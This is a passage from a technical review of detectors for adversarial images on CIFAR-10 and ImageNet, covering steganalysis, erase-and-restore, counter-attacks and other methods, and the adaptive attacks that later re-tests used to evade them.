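Liu and colleagues expect poor results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the pictures are too small, but they give no figures for either dataset. Counting supports this expectation. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 29 = 928 horizontal runs of three differences, fewer than three for each of SPAM's 343 probabilities. One channel of a 224 × 224 photograph has 49,504 runs, or about 144 for each probability. SRM would compute 11 numbers for every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture. But CW2 changes each value more on CIFAR-10, which could offset some of the noise in the measurements, so only a test could show how large the disadvantage is.

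The team also tried to concentrate the measurements on the pixels that an attacker is most likely to change. The defender finds these pixels by attacking the incoming picture 100 times, aiming at 100 randomly chosen labels, and averaging the size of the change at each pixel. The map of these averages is much the same whether the picture is clean or already attacked, so the defender does not need the original.

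The team attacked 40,000 ImageNet photographs on a VGG-16 network. They set κ = 0 for CW2 and counted any wrong label as a success. They trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on 10,000 photographs. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

| Measurements | FGSM, 2 grey levels | DeepFool | CW2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94.3%, 5.1% | 84.8%, 14.5% | 67.8%, 30.4% |
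| SPAM with map | 97.0%, 2.8% | 86.3%, 11.3% | 83.0%, 19.8% |
| SRM | 97.9%, 2.4% | 94.9%, 5.6% | 90.9%, 11.9% |
| SRM with map | 98.1%, 1.9% | 95.3%, 5.0% | 93.4%, 7.7% |

CW2 is the hardest attack for all four versions, as we'd expect of detectors that look only for traces in the pixels. But the gap narrows from 26 points to 5 as the measurements become richer. This means that much of SPAM's difficulty with CW2 comes from its simpler measurements, not from a lack of evidence in the photograph. The steganalysis network that Bonnet and colleagues trained only on FGSM images did slightly better still.

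A defender does not know which attack to expect, so Liu and colleagues suggest running a series of detectors, one for each common attack. Their false alarms would accumulate. With SRM and the map, the false positive rates are 1.9% for FGSM, 2.9% for BIM (also at 2 grey levels), 5.0% for DeepFool and 7.7% for CW2. The combined rate would range from 7.7%, if the four detectors flagged the same clean pictures, to 17.5%, if they flagged entirely different ones.

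### Erasing and restoring pixels

Zuo and Zeng (2020), in *Erase and Restore*, designed a detector called Themis specifically for L2 attacks. Their idea is that the many small changes in a CW2 image fool the classifier only in combination, so destroying some of them should break the attack. The detector works as follows:

1. Erase 10% of the pixels at random.
2. Fill the holes by inpainting, which estimates the missing pixels from those around them.
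3. Repeat with different random pixels until there are 11 restored copies.
4. Run the original and the copies through the classifier, and give all the outputs to a second, trained classifier that decides whether the picture is adversarial.

Inpainting is essential because erasing pixels alone makes the classifier mislabel clean pictures too. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, erasing between 5% and 15% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 100% to between 24% and 36%. Inpainting brought it back to between 90.5% and 96.6%. On attacked versions of the same pictures, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 3% and 7%. When Zuo and Zeng erased and restored 5% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the classifier labelled 96.3% of the clean ones correctly, and about 4% of attacks still succeeded.

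It may seem surprising that losing a tenth of the pixels is enough, but a rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the true label leads the target by m logits in the clean picture and that CW2 ends with the target ahead by κ. The perturbation has then shifted the balance by m + κ. If the effect is spread evenly over the pixels, erasing 10% of them leaves a shift of 0.9(m + κ), and the true label wins again whenever

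0.9(m + κ) < m, or κ < m/9.

Under these assumptions, the attack always fails at κ = 0. With m = 10, it would need κ above about 1.1 to survive the erasure. Zuo and Zeng tested κ only at 0, 0.4 and 1, so their results provide little evidence about high-confidence CW2. The calculation leaves out any further disturbance from the inpainting, which may push the image back across the boundary even at a somewhat higher κ.

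The next table shows detection rates for CW2 at κ = 0, followed by false positive rates, for different numbers of restored copies. The final classifier here is AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules.

| Restored copies | CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's network | CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | ImageNet, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100%, 0.0% | 99.2%, 0.9% | 93.1%, 6.6% |
| 5 | 100%, 0.0% | 99.2%, 0.7% | 96.5%, 2.8% |
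| 7 | 100%, 0.0% | 99.3%, 0.9% | 97.9%, 2.1% |
| 11 | 99.8%, 0.0% | 99.0%, 0.8% | 98.4%, 1.4% |

Three copies are enough on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet both error rates keep falling as copies are added, up to 11. The likely reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has 10. The outputs for 11 copies and the original contain 120 probabilities on CIFAR-10, which a classifier can easily handle, but 12,000 on ImageNet. Zuo and Zeng therefore use principal component analysis to compress each ImageNet output to 10 numbers, keeping the directions in which the outputs vary most. The number of outputs limits how many directions the method can find. Three copies and the original allow at most three, so with fewer copies the detector also loses information from each output. With 11 copies, the results on the two datasets differ little.

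On a ResNet50, Zuo and Zeng's detector, Themis, caught 98.4% of CW2 images with 1.4% false positives, while NIC caught 96% with 14.6% false positives. Zuo and Zeng present this as a clear improvement, but Themis had the advantage of training on thousands of CW2 images, while NIC trained only on clean pictures. Themis can recognise at least one attack it was not trained on. After training on CW2 images from one CIFAR-10 network, it caught 96% to 97% of DeepFool images from that network and another. Zuo and Zeng did not test DeepFool on ImageNet.

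They also tried an adaptive attack, but only on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at κ = 0. It restarted CW2 up to 100 times per picture and kept any result that passed the detector. This succeeded for 4% of the pictures. They chose κ = 0 because a higher value puts an extra constraint on the attacker. But by the calculation above, a higher κ would also help an image survive the erasing.

### Noise reduction that depends on the picture

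Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, argue that one filter cannot suit every picture. Strong filtering barely affects a handwritten digit but can destroy what matters in a photograph. Their detector chooses the filter from the picture's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ, with the sum over grey levels i from 0 to 255,

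where pᵢ is the share of pixels at level i. For colour pictures, the detector averages the entropies of the three channels. A picture of one uniform grey has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8.

If the entropy is below 4, the detector reduces each channel to two levels. It uses four levels between 4 and 5, and six above 5. Above 5 it also smooths the picture by averaging each pixel with those up to three places away in its row and column, but keeps the smoothed value only where it is closer to the original pixel than the reduced value without smoothing. The detector flags the picture if the classifier labels the filtered version differently from the original. Unlike feature squeezing, it needs no threshold for how much the probabilities may change.

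The team tuned these settings on FGSM images alone and tested them on MNIST and ImageNet. On Inception v3, the detector caught all 98 successful CW2 images at κ = 0 and all 100 at each of four higher κ values up to 4. Given 98 detections out of 98, the true detection rate at κ = 0 is probably at least 96%. Filtering also restored the correct label for 91 of those 98 images.

False alarms are harder to judge because the team counted 8 among the clean pictures for κ = 0 but only 2 for each higher κ. κ has no effect on a clean picture, so the samples must have differed or one of the counts is wrong. Larger samples gave false-alarm rates in the same range, at 6.9% of 767 clean photographs in the DeepFool test on GoogLeNet and 9.4% of 939 in the FGSM test at 1 grey level.

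FGSM was again harder to detect than CW2. The detection rate on GoogLeNet was 94.5% for DeepFool, 89.6% for FGSM at 1 grey level and 78.9% for FGSM at 2 grey levels. Larger perturbations survive the filter better, a weakness shared by feature squeezing.

Liang and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10, and their method of choosing a filter might not suit it. Entropy measures the variety of brightness in a picture, not its size, so a colourful 32 × 32 picture can easily score above 5. The detector would then smooth it with a cross-shaped filter seven pixels wide, more than a fifth of the picture's width. In the *Feature Squeezing* tests, even a 3 × 3 median filter disturbed clean CIFAR-10 pictures more than clean ImageNet ones. This detector may therefore do better on large photographs than on small ones, though that is a guess.

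### Attacking the image a second time

Defenders can also use CW2's efficiency to detect it, by attacking an incoming picture again and measuring the perturbation needed to change its label. A very small perturbation suggests that someone has already attacked the picture. Earlier researchers had tested this counter-attack on small images. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) proves under what conditions it must succeed against CW2 and tests it on ImageNet.

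The proof concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network divides the space of pictures into a finite number of regions, and its logits are linear within each one. The argument has four steps:

1. Once the attack has changed the label, the loss f is zero, and only the length of the perturbation remains to be minimised. The next step therefore moves the picture back towards the original, so the attack cannot settle anywhere inside the wrong region.
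2. If a successful attack converges, it must converge to a point x* on the decision boundary.
3. Suppose that the first attack stops within a small distance ε of x*. The counter-attack starts there and heads back across the boundary. If its steps are small enough and it gives enough weight to changing the label, it never strays more than 3ε from x*.
4. The counter-attack's perturbation therefore shrinks to zero as the first attack runs longer. Clean pictures almost never lie exactly on a boundary, so the perturbations they need do not shrink. The AUC tends to 1.

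The limit does not depend on the number of pixels or classes, so a long enough attack should be perfectly detectable on either dataset. But the proof does not show how many steps that takes. It also assumes plain gradient descent with steadily shrinking step sizes, whereas practical versions of CW2 usually use Adam. Rottmann and colleagues could check the assumptions only on a toy problem with two-dimensional points and a network with eight hidden units, where the AUC reached 1.

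They ran 1,000 steps of both attacks on real pictures. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked pictures, the AUC was 0.991. At the threshold with the highest accuracy, the detector caught 96.1% of attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. On ImageNet, with 500 pictures in each group and an Inception network, the AUC was 0.960. The drop is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though they call it minor.

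Incomplete convergence might explain the fall. If 1,000 steps of the attack leave an ImageNet picture relatively farther past the boundary, the counter-attack has farther to go. The counter-attack returned 99.94% of the CIFAR-10 pictures to their original label but only 97.2% of the ImageNet ones. Incomplete convergence would fit that gap, but so would a boundary where several of the 1,000 labels meet, and the two datasets were also tested on different networks.

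The paper's headline AUC of 0.9973 comes from an ImageNet test that used the L0 and L∞ versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, one as the attack and the other as the counter-attack, rather than CW2 for both. The results for mixed pairs are also ambiguous, because the table's labels and the text explaining the table give opposite orders for the two attacks. An L0 counter-attack against CW2 on ImageNet has an AUC of 0.993 according to the table's labels and 0.958 according to the text.

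The proof does not cover an adaptive attacker, and Rottmann and colleagues do not claim that it does. An attacker could try to evade the detector by raising κ, which the proof sets to 0. When the perturbation is roughly twice as long, the attacked picture is as far from the boundary as the clean one was, so distance no longer separates them. The team left tests with higher κ for future work. Attacks that do not minimise the perturbation, such as FGSM, can also leave a picture well beyond the boundary, and the counter-attack detects them less reliably. The steganalysis detectors have nearly the opposite weakness, since CW2 is the hardest attack for them to detect.

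### Noise tolerance and steps to the boundary

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, also attack each incoming picture, but they flag pictures that lie too far from a boundary. This rule is the opposite of the counter-attack detector's because the two teams assume different attackers. Rottmann and colleagues assume the attacker stopped as soon as the label changed, while Yu and colleagues assume the attacker knows about the detector and has pushed the picture deep into the wrong region to make its label stable.

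Their detector checks two properties of clean pictures:

- Random noise hardly changes the classifier's answer. The detector adds noise and measures the L1 distance between the two lists of probabilities.
- A deliberate attack changes the label quickly. The detector counts the gradient steps needed to reach a randomly chosen label, and the steps needed to reach any other label.

The detector raises an alarm if any of the three measurements is too high. An adversarial image just past the decision boundary should fail the noise test. Moving it farther past the boundary makes it stable against noise but increases the number of steps needed to cross back, so an attacker who wants to pass both tests has to meet conflicting requirements.

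The team tested this with an attack that adds a term to its objective for each measurement. When the attack used small steps on ImageNet, the noise test alone caught 58.5% of the images and the count of steps to a chosen label caught 20.5%, each at a false positive rate of 20%. When the attack's steps were ten times as large, the noise test caught 6.6% and the step count caught 72.4%.

In the worst case for the defender, the full detector caught 49% of these attacks on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 20%. At a rate of 10%, it caught 26% and 19%. Feature squeezing caught almost no attacks of the same kind on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues' description of the CIFAR-10 results as slightly worse is true only of the worst cases. Averaged over the six versions of the attack at the 20% rate, the full detector caught 71% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet. An attacker can pick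 the best version, so the worst case is the fairer measure of security. Neither detector would be practical at these false positive rates, and later researchers found stronger attacks.

Yu and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker result on CIFAR-10. The first is that their CIFAR-10 network tolerated much less random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 (2.6 grey levels), compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network. They attribute this to a lack of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) and too little variety in the training pictures. The noise has a typical L2 length of 0.55 on CIFAR-10, about twice that of the next-label CW2 perturbation in *Feature Squeezing*. On ImageNet its typical length is 39, which is 58 times that of the corresponding perturbation. The detector can therefore add much more noise to an ImageNet picture without disrupting the classifier.

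The second reason is that clean CIFAR-10 pictures lie farther from a boundary, because they have fewer dimensions. Yu and colleagues base this on theoretical work, including that of Shafahi and colleagues, whose result may guarantee nothing about real photographs. But measurements support the claim when distance is measured as the change per value, which is the measure that matters for the L∞ attack their detector uses. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was also so confident on clean pictures that an attack needed very many steps to reach any other label, so counting the steps was useless there. All of these reasons except the number of dimensions concern the networks and their training more than the size of the pictures.

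The team also tested an oblivious attacker on ImageNet. With perturbations of up to 0.03, or about 8 grey levels, and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of those labelled "CW". When the limit rose to 0.1, the "CW" figure fell to 57%. This "CW" attack uses Carlini and Wagner's margin loss within a fixed L∞ limit, so unlike in CW2, nothing keeps its images near the decision boundary. The noise test should catch true CW2 images at κ = 0 more easily, but the paper reports no result for them.

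### Fuller use of an image's neighbours

The original LID detector reduces the distances to a picture's nearest neighbours to one average per layer. In *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (2022), Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper proposed multiLID, which keeps more of this information by passing each logarithm ln(rᵢ/rₖ) to the final classifier instead of averaging them.

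Averaging can hide differences in how an image's neighbours are spaced. Four neighbours at distances 1, 4, 4 and 4 give an LID of 2.9, and so do four at distances 2, 2, 4 and 4. The original detector therefore cannot tell these images apart, although one has a single very close neighbour and the other has two moderately close ones. However, multiLID may correct only part of LID's weakness on ImageNet, because it cannot supply the same-class neighbours that a small batch lacks.

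*Provable Adversarial Detection* compares a picture's neighbours in two different spaces. One is the classifier's feature space, where pictures of the same class form clusters. The other holds the pictures themselves after "prime quantization", which works as follows:

1. Multiply each colour value, which lies between 0 and 1, by 10ᵏ and drop the fraction. (This k is a resolution, not a number of neighbours.)
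2. Replace the result with the prime number just below or just above it. A secret bit for each value determines which.
3. Divide by 10ᵏ again.

With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

An attack moves a picture towards the wrong class in the feature space but should barely affect its neighbours in the quantized space. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares two groups of points by the distances within each group, so the groups need not share a space. If three neighbours are 1, 1 and 1 apart in one space and 1, 5 and 5 apart in the other, no pairing makes the distances agree, and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is large. The detector takes these measurements for the nearest neighbours and for fixed cluster centres, adds a comparison of their class labels, and gives the six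 resulting numbers to an SVM.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the detector's accuracy was 97.0% against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 97.8% against PGD, compared with 86.0% and 74.4% for feature squeezing. It needs both kinds of neighbourhood, since the nearest neighbours alone gave 76.2% against Carlini–Wagner and the cluster centres alone gave 66.5%. Its ImageNet scores with the same type of network are slightly higher than its CIFAR-10 scores, so it shows no sign of weakening on ImageNet against an oblivious attacker.

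The prime numbers may contribute less than the name suggests. The paper illustrates its bounds with k = 4. The widest gap between primes below 10,000 is 36, which corresponds to 0.92 of a grey level, so prime quantization at that resolution moves each colour value by less than one grey level and leaves the picture almost unchanged. A change of a whole grey level still alters the quantized value, because it covers about 39 steps on the scale and must pass at least one prime. If the experiments used a similar resolution, the detector in effect compares neighbours by pixels with neighbours by features. That would explain why CW2's small pixel changes do so little to hide it from this detector, because the attack still has to move the picture in the feature space to change its label.

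The guarantee is narrower than the title implies. For an adversarial picture, the squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance is, with high probability, at least

2θ(1 − θ)·(γ − D)², if γ is larger than D, and otherwise 0.

Here θ is the share of neighbours in an outer group in the feature space, γ is the gap between that group and the inner one, and D is the greatest distance between any two neighbours in the quantized space. If an attacker arranges the features so that γ is smaller than D, the guarantee is vacuous. The theorem about separating clean from adversarial pictures can also be vacuous, because its margin can be zero. Where the margin is positive, it grows with the number of colour values and the square of the L∞ size, which should make detection easier for large images and fixed-budget attacks. CW2 sets no L∞ limit, so it is unclear what the theorem predicts for it.

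The proof therefore does not rule out a successful adaptive attack. In the paper's tests, an attacker who knew the design but not the secret bits reduced the detection rate to between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images.

### What detection costs at ImageNet scale

These detectors differ greatly in cost, and most of that cost falls on clean pictures, because nearly every incoming picture is clean.

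| Detector | Preparation | Work for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| SRM with map | A trained detector for each attack | 34,671 measurements and 100 attacks |
| Themis | Training on CW2 images | 11 restorations and 12 passes through the classifier |
| Adaptive noise reduction | Choice of filter settings | One filter and two passes, in under a second |
| Counter-attack | Choice of a threshold | One Carlini–Wagner attack, 1,000 steps in the tests |
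| Noise and steps | Choice of three thresholds | About 5 seconds for a clean picture |
| Prime quantization | Reference pictures, cluster centres and an SVM | Neighbour searches and four Gromov–Wasserstein distances |

Running a counter-attack on each of 100,000 pictures would take one computer about 24 days at the speed the feature squeezing team measured for next-label CW2 on ImageNet. The detector of Yu and colleagues would need about six days. Making the SRM map for one picture would take 34 minutes. Newer hardware and faster attacks would shorten all these times, but a defender can't simply cut the number of steps, because the counter-attack depends on an efficient attack that comes close to the boundary.

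The amount of computation a detector needs depends on more than image size. Yu and colleagues' detector takes 5.6 seconds for a clean CIFAR-10 image and 5.0 for a clean ImageNet one, because it spends nearly all of that time trying to change the image's label to any other, which takes many steps on both datasets. For Themis, the number of classes determines how much the classifier's outputs must be compressed, and that compression means more restored copies are needed. NIC trains a model for every layer, so its computation depends on the network's depth and width.

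Making CW2 images for training also takes a long time. Themis used 15,000 of them, which at the same speed would take about three and a half days to make for ImageNet and half as long for CIFAR-10. Adaptive noise reduction avoids this delay because it was tuned on FGSM, a much faster attack. None of the six methods retrains the image classifier, so a defender can add any of them to an existing ImageNet network. But Themis, the SRM detectors and prime quantization each include a trained component, which may need new examples whenever the classifier or the expected attacks change.

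## Tests in which the attacker knows the detector

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections were measured against oblivious attackers. Many of those rates fall close to zero on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the attacker knows the detector.

### How an adaptive test works

CW2 minimises the length of the perturbation plus a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. An adaptive version adds another loss for the detector:

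‖δ‖₂² + c·( f(x + δ) + g(x + δ) ),

where f is the classifier's loss and g falls to zero once the detector's score drops below its alarm threshold. A fixed-budget attack can include the same extra term.

When testers fix the size of the perturbation, they report the share of attacked images that the detector still flags. When they instead let the attack search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, they report the extra distortion, which is how much larger the perturbation has to be than without the detector. A detector that catches none of the attacked images may still have forced the attacker to triple the perturbation.

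An adaptive attack proves that a detector is weak if it succeeds, but it may fail only because the attacker chose a poor objective. In their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner attacked the Bayesian-uncertainty half of KD+BU, which relies on dropout, the random switching-off of units in the classifier. Their first adaptive attack still left 60% of the images detected. The detector computes its score from probabilities, and their scale varies too much for any single value of c to work. CW2 uses logits for the same reason. After Carlini and Wagner rewrote the objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

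### Ten detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Adaptive attacks evaded all ten detectors in that study. Six had already done much worse against an oblivious CW2 attacker than their designers believed. The table gives the main results for six of the ten. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Detector | Oblivious CW2 detected, MNIST | Oblivious CW2 detected, CIFAR-10 | L2 size without and with the detector, MNIST | L2 size without and with the detector, CIFAR-10 |
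|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on attacked pictures (two detectors) | about 98% | 70%, with 40% false positives | 2.05 → 2.26 and 2.31 | less than 5% larger |
| Network attached to an inner layer | – | 81%, with 28% false positives | – | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Linear classifiers on inner layers (first stage only) | 62%, with 37% false positives | 56%, with 40% false positives | – | – |
| Kernel density | works | fails | 2.05 → 3.81 | – |
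| Dropout | 75% | 95% | 2.05 → 3.68 | about 5 times as large, at 1.1 |

Several detectors that worked on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10. The two networks trained on adversarial images caught nearly every CW2 image on MNIST but were almost useless on CIFAR-10, even though Carlini and Wagner had trained them on CW2 images. Kernel density, the other half of KD+BU, also failed on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of the adversarial images as more typical of their new class than the originals were of their true class.

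One of the detectors that failed used principal component analysis, which rewrites each picture as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training pictures vary along them. On MNIST, the last patterns contributed far more to adversarial images than to clean ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit, where clean pictures almost always have zeros and the attack puts small positive values. The detector had learned a quirk of MNIST. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

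This is an earlier case of detectors weakening on a harder dataset. The number of classes can't be the cause, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten. A CIFAR-10 picture has about four times as many values as an MNIST picture, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was less accurate (91.5%, compared with 99.4%). But the blank borders show that the content of the pictures can be enough to weaken a detector. Not every detector weakened, since the dropout detector caught more CW2 images on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

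The linear classifiers on inner layers help separate the effect of CW2 from that of ImageNet, because they had already been tested on ImageNet. Their first stage caught 80% of adversarial images from an older attack there, with no false positives. Carlini and Wagner trained the same design on CW2 images from the two smaller datasets, and it did little better than guessing. They did not repeat the ImageNet test, but the design's failure on images 28 and 32 pixels a side means that large photographs aren't needed to explain its weakness. The inner-layer network also did worse against CW2. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of FGSM images but only 81% of CW2 images, while flagging more than a quarter of clean images.

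Evading the detectors generally took little extra distortion. On CIFAR-10, evading the inner-layer network raised the root-mean-square change from 0.8 to 1.0 grey levels per value. The dropout detector did best, forcing a change of about 5, but Carlini and Wagner judged even that imperceptible. On MNIST, though, people could begin to notice the perturbations needed to evade the kernel density detector.

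Blurring each image with a 3 × 3 average undid 80% of ordinary CW2 attacks. But when Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as another layer of the network and attacked the combined network, they did not need a larger perturbation. Ordinary CW2 images are fragile because an attacker who doesn't know about the defense has no reason to make them more robust, so their fragility gives a defender little protection against an attacker who does.

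### Feature squeezing and combinations of detectors

Feature squeezing relies on the same fragility but combines several filters, in the hope that an attacker cannot evade them all. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues) tested an early version, which lacked the non-local means filter, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an adaptive attack that succeeded on every image.

On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 size of the perturbation was 0.214 without any defence and 0.601 with the combined detector, or about 1.0 and 2.8 grey levels per value. The attacked images had a lower average detector score than clean ones (0.168 compared with 0.225), so no threshold could separate the two groups in the right direction on average. The median filter alone gave no protection, since evading it took a perturbation of 0.205, slightly less than with no defence.

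Evading the colour reduction alone took a perturbation of 0.945, more than the 0.601 needed to evade the full detector. This is surprising because an image that evades the full detector should nearly always evade the colour reduction too. The most likely explanation is that the attack on colour reduction alone was inefficient and 0.945 is an overestimate. Figures for extra distortion, like detection rates, depend on the attacker's skill.

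He et al. also combined three unrelated CIFAR-10 detectors: kernel density, the inner-layer network and one of the networks trained on attacked pictures. Evading all three at once raised the L2 size of the perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18. Combining the detectors added little protection because their weaknesses overlapped. Images made to evade the inner-layer network also evaded kernel density 92% of the time and the remaining detector 51% of the time.

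On ImageNet, an attacker may be able to evade feature squeezing without knowing about it. Yu and colleagues also ran their fixed-budget "CW" attack against feature squeezing, without adapting it to the detector. At a false positive rate of 10%, feature squeezing caught 34% of the attacked images when the perturbation was limited to about 8 grey levels, and 2% when the limit was about 25. The much higher detection rates that its designers reported for CW2 came from images close to the decision boundary, so they depended on the attacker keeping the perturbation small.

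### Outside tests of ImageNet detectors

By 2020 most designers were running adaptive attacks on their own detectors. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen recent defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Nearly all had withstood their designers' adaptive attacks, but the new attacks weakened every one. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

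One of the thirteen was Yu and colleagues' detector, which checks that a picture tolerates random noise and lies only a few steps from a decision boundary. Its designers had reported worst-case detection rates of 49% on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 20%. Under the limits they set, the new attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacked images on either dataset.

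The original test had failed for reasons unrelated to the detector's strength. The designers' attack had to satisfy four objectives, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could reduce all four together. They also noticed that two standard losses, which usually give similar results, had success rates of 8.5% and 32% here. This led them to a non-standard step in the designers' code, which left out the sign of the gradient. Their own, simpler attack began with an adversarial image far inside the wrong region and searched along the line back to the original image for a point that passed both checks.

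Adversarial images that passed both checks usually existed, so the conflict between the checks, which the designers had relied on, did not reliably stop attacks. The conflict makes a typical attack harder, but it doesn't make passing both checks impossible, since clean photographs already do so.

In the next large re-test, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 detectors and one ImageNet detector. The ImageNet detector, by Liu and colleagues, uses steganalysis to look for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues argue that optimising a weighted sum of objectives often wastes the permitted perturbation, for example by making an image look extremely clean to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. At each step,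 their attack works only on whichever goal it has not yet met.

The table shows how often the attack gave an image a randomly chosen wrong label and got it past the detector. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.01 of the full brightness range, or about 2.6 grey levels. The designers' column gives the highest success rate that Bryniarski and colleagues take from each original paper.

| Detector | Dataset | Success in designers' tests | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
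|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (plants weaknesses that attacks will reveal) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense layer analysis (second network on activations) | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency (compares two classifiers) | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis with SPAM measurements | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |

With a limit of 8 grey levels, the attack succeeded every time on both datasets at a false positive rate of 5%. The 50% column is an extreme case, since no service could reject half of its clean images. At that rate, if attacked images scored exactly like clean ones, the detector would flag half of them too, so 54% on ImageNet means the detector was close to guessing.

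The steganalysis result comes from a modified version of the detector. The original code was hard to use, so the team rebuilt the detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network. As they describe it, their version relates each pixel difference to one earlier difference rather than two, which gives 49 probabilities instead of 343. They also skipped the richer SRM measurements because they considered the added benefit marginal. That is hard to accept for CW2, which Liu and colleagues detected far better with SRM than with SPAM. The same kind of attack may well defeat SRM, but the team didn't test this.

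### Attacks that imitate clean activations

These attacks all needed some tailoring, which Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. Many detectors assume that adversarial images produce unusual activations somewhere in the network, so the paper's attack changes a batch of images until their activations statistically match those of clean images.

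The new attack was developed on a CIFAR-10 network against a detector that examines whole sets of images. That detector had caught standard attacks every time from sets of 30 to 50 images. With the new attack, 97% of images still fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 6% of sets of 300 images. Its false positive rate was 5%, so it barely distinguished these sets from clean ones.

The attacker still had to trade off evading the detector against fooling the classifier. When the attack put little weight on imitation, every image fooled the classifier, but the detector recognised 20% of the sets. Too much weight reduced detection to 0.3%, but only 58% of the images then fooled the classifier.

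An attack that matched only the fifth layer cut detection there to 3% but left it at 100% on the fourteenth. This supports the idea behind detectors such as NIC, which check many layers. But when the attack matched every layer at once, detection fell to between 0% and 3% throughout the network. Kaya and colleagues report that, without customisation, the attack brought five published detectors close to chance. The designers of three of them had tested adaptive attacks and considered their detectors secure.

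### Replies from defenders

Detector designers have responded to such results in several ways, and the NIC team proposes randomising the detector. An attacker who cannot predict which version of the detector will check an image must find a perturbation that passes many versions, which takes a longer search.

Dropout is the best evidence that randomness can help, since it made attackers use five times as much distortion on CIFAR-10. But random defences tend to look stronger than they are when attackers do not average over the randomness. Tramèr and colleagues found this with ME-Net, a CIFAR-10 defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. A standard attack left the classifier with 35% accuracy. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random versions of the picture at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. ME-Net is not a detector, but Themis, the detector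 that erases and restores random pixels, works on a similar principle, and its designers tested only an attack that restarted CW2 repeatedly. Averaging would be a harder test, though each step would need about 40 times as many gradient calculations.

Making attacks take more time and work can be worthwhile even if every attack eventually succeeds. Attacks by He and colleagues took up to three minutes per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bryniarski and colleagues' tests took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet with one graphics card, partly because the steganalysis detector could check only one image per second. Such delays are manageable for someone who needs to get one picture past a filter, but probably not for someone uploading a million. However, the defender also has to do extra work for every clean picture, and much of the attacker's effort goes into designing the attack,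 which nobody has to repeat once the code is public.

Real attackers may have no access to the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested this case on MNIST by splitting the training data between attacker and defender. The attacker trained a substitute and attacked that. Without a detector, 98% of the images also fooled the defender's network, with a mean L2 perturbation of 5.1. With one of the trained networks as detector, the success rate was again 98%, with a mean perturbation of 5.3. Even against the dropout detector, 90% of the images transferred, and a 15% larger perturbation raised that to 98%. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gave little protection, at least on MNIST. A secret that an attacker cannot imitate by training a copy, such as the secret bits in prime quantization, may work better. However, only the designers of prime quantization have tested it against such an attacker,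 and only on small images.

Detectors held up best in these re-tests when they were trained on attacks aimed at the detectors themselves. Tramèr and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 defence that trains one such detector for each class. With perturbations of up to 8 grey levels and a false positive rate of 5%, the stronger version had a robust accuracy of 55% in its designers' tests and 37% under the new attack. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so Tramèr and colleagues thought the remaining robustness was probably real. Ordinary adversarial training of a classifier still achieves more than 37% without any detector, as one might expect from Tramèr's later proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

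### Automated testing

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that people had to design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool could evaluate a defence comprehensively. AutoAttack, the best tool then available, only partly succeeded against two of the defences that Tramèr's team broke completely, and researchers could not apply it directly to many detectors.

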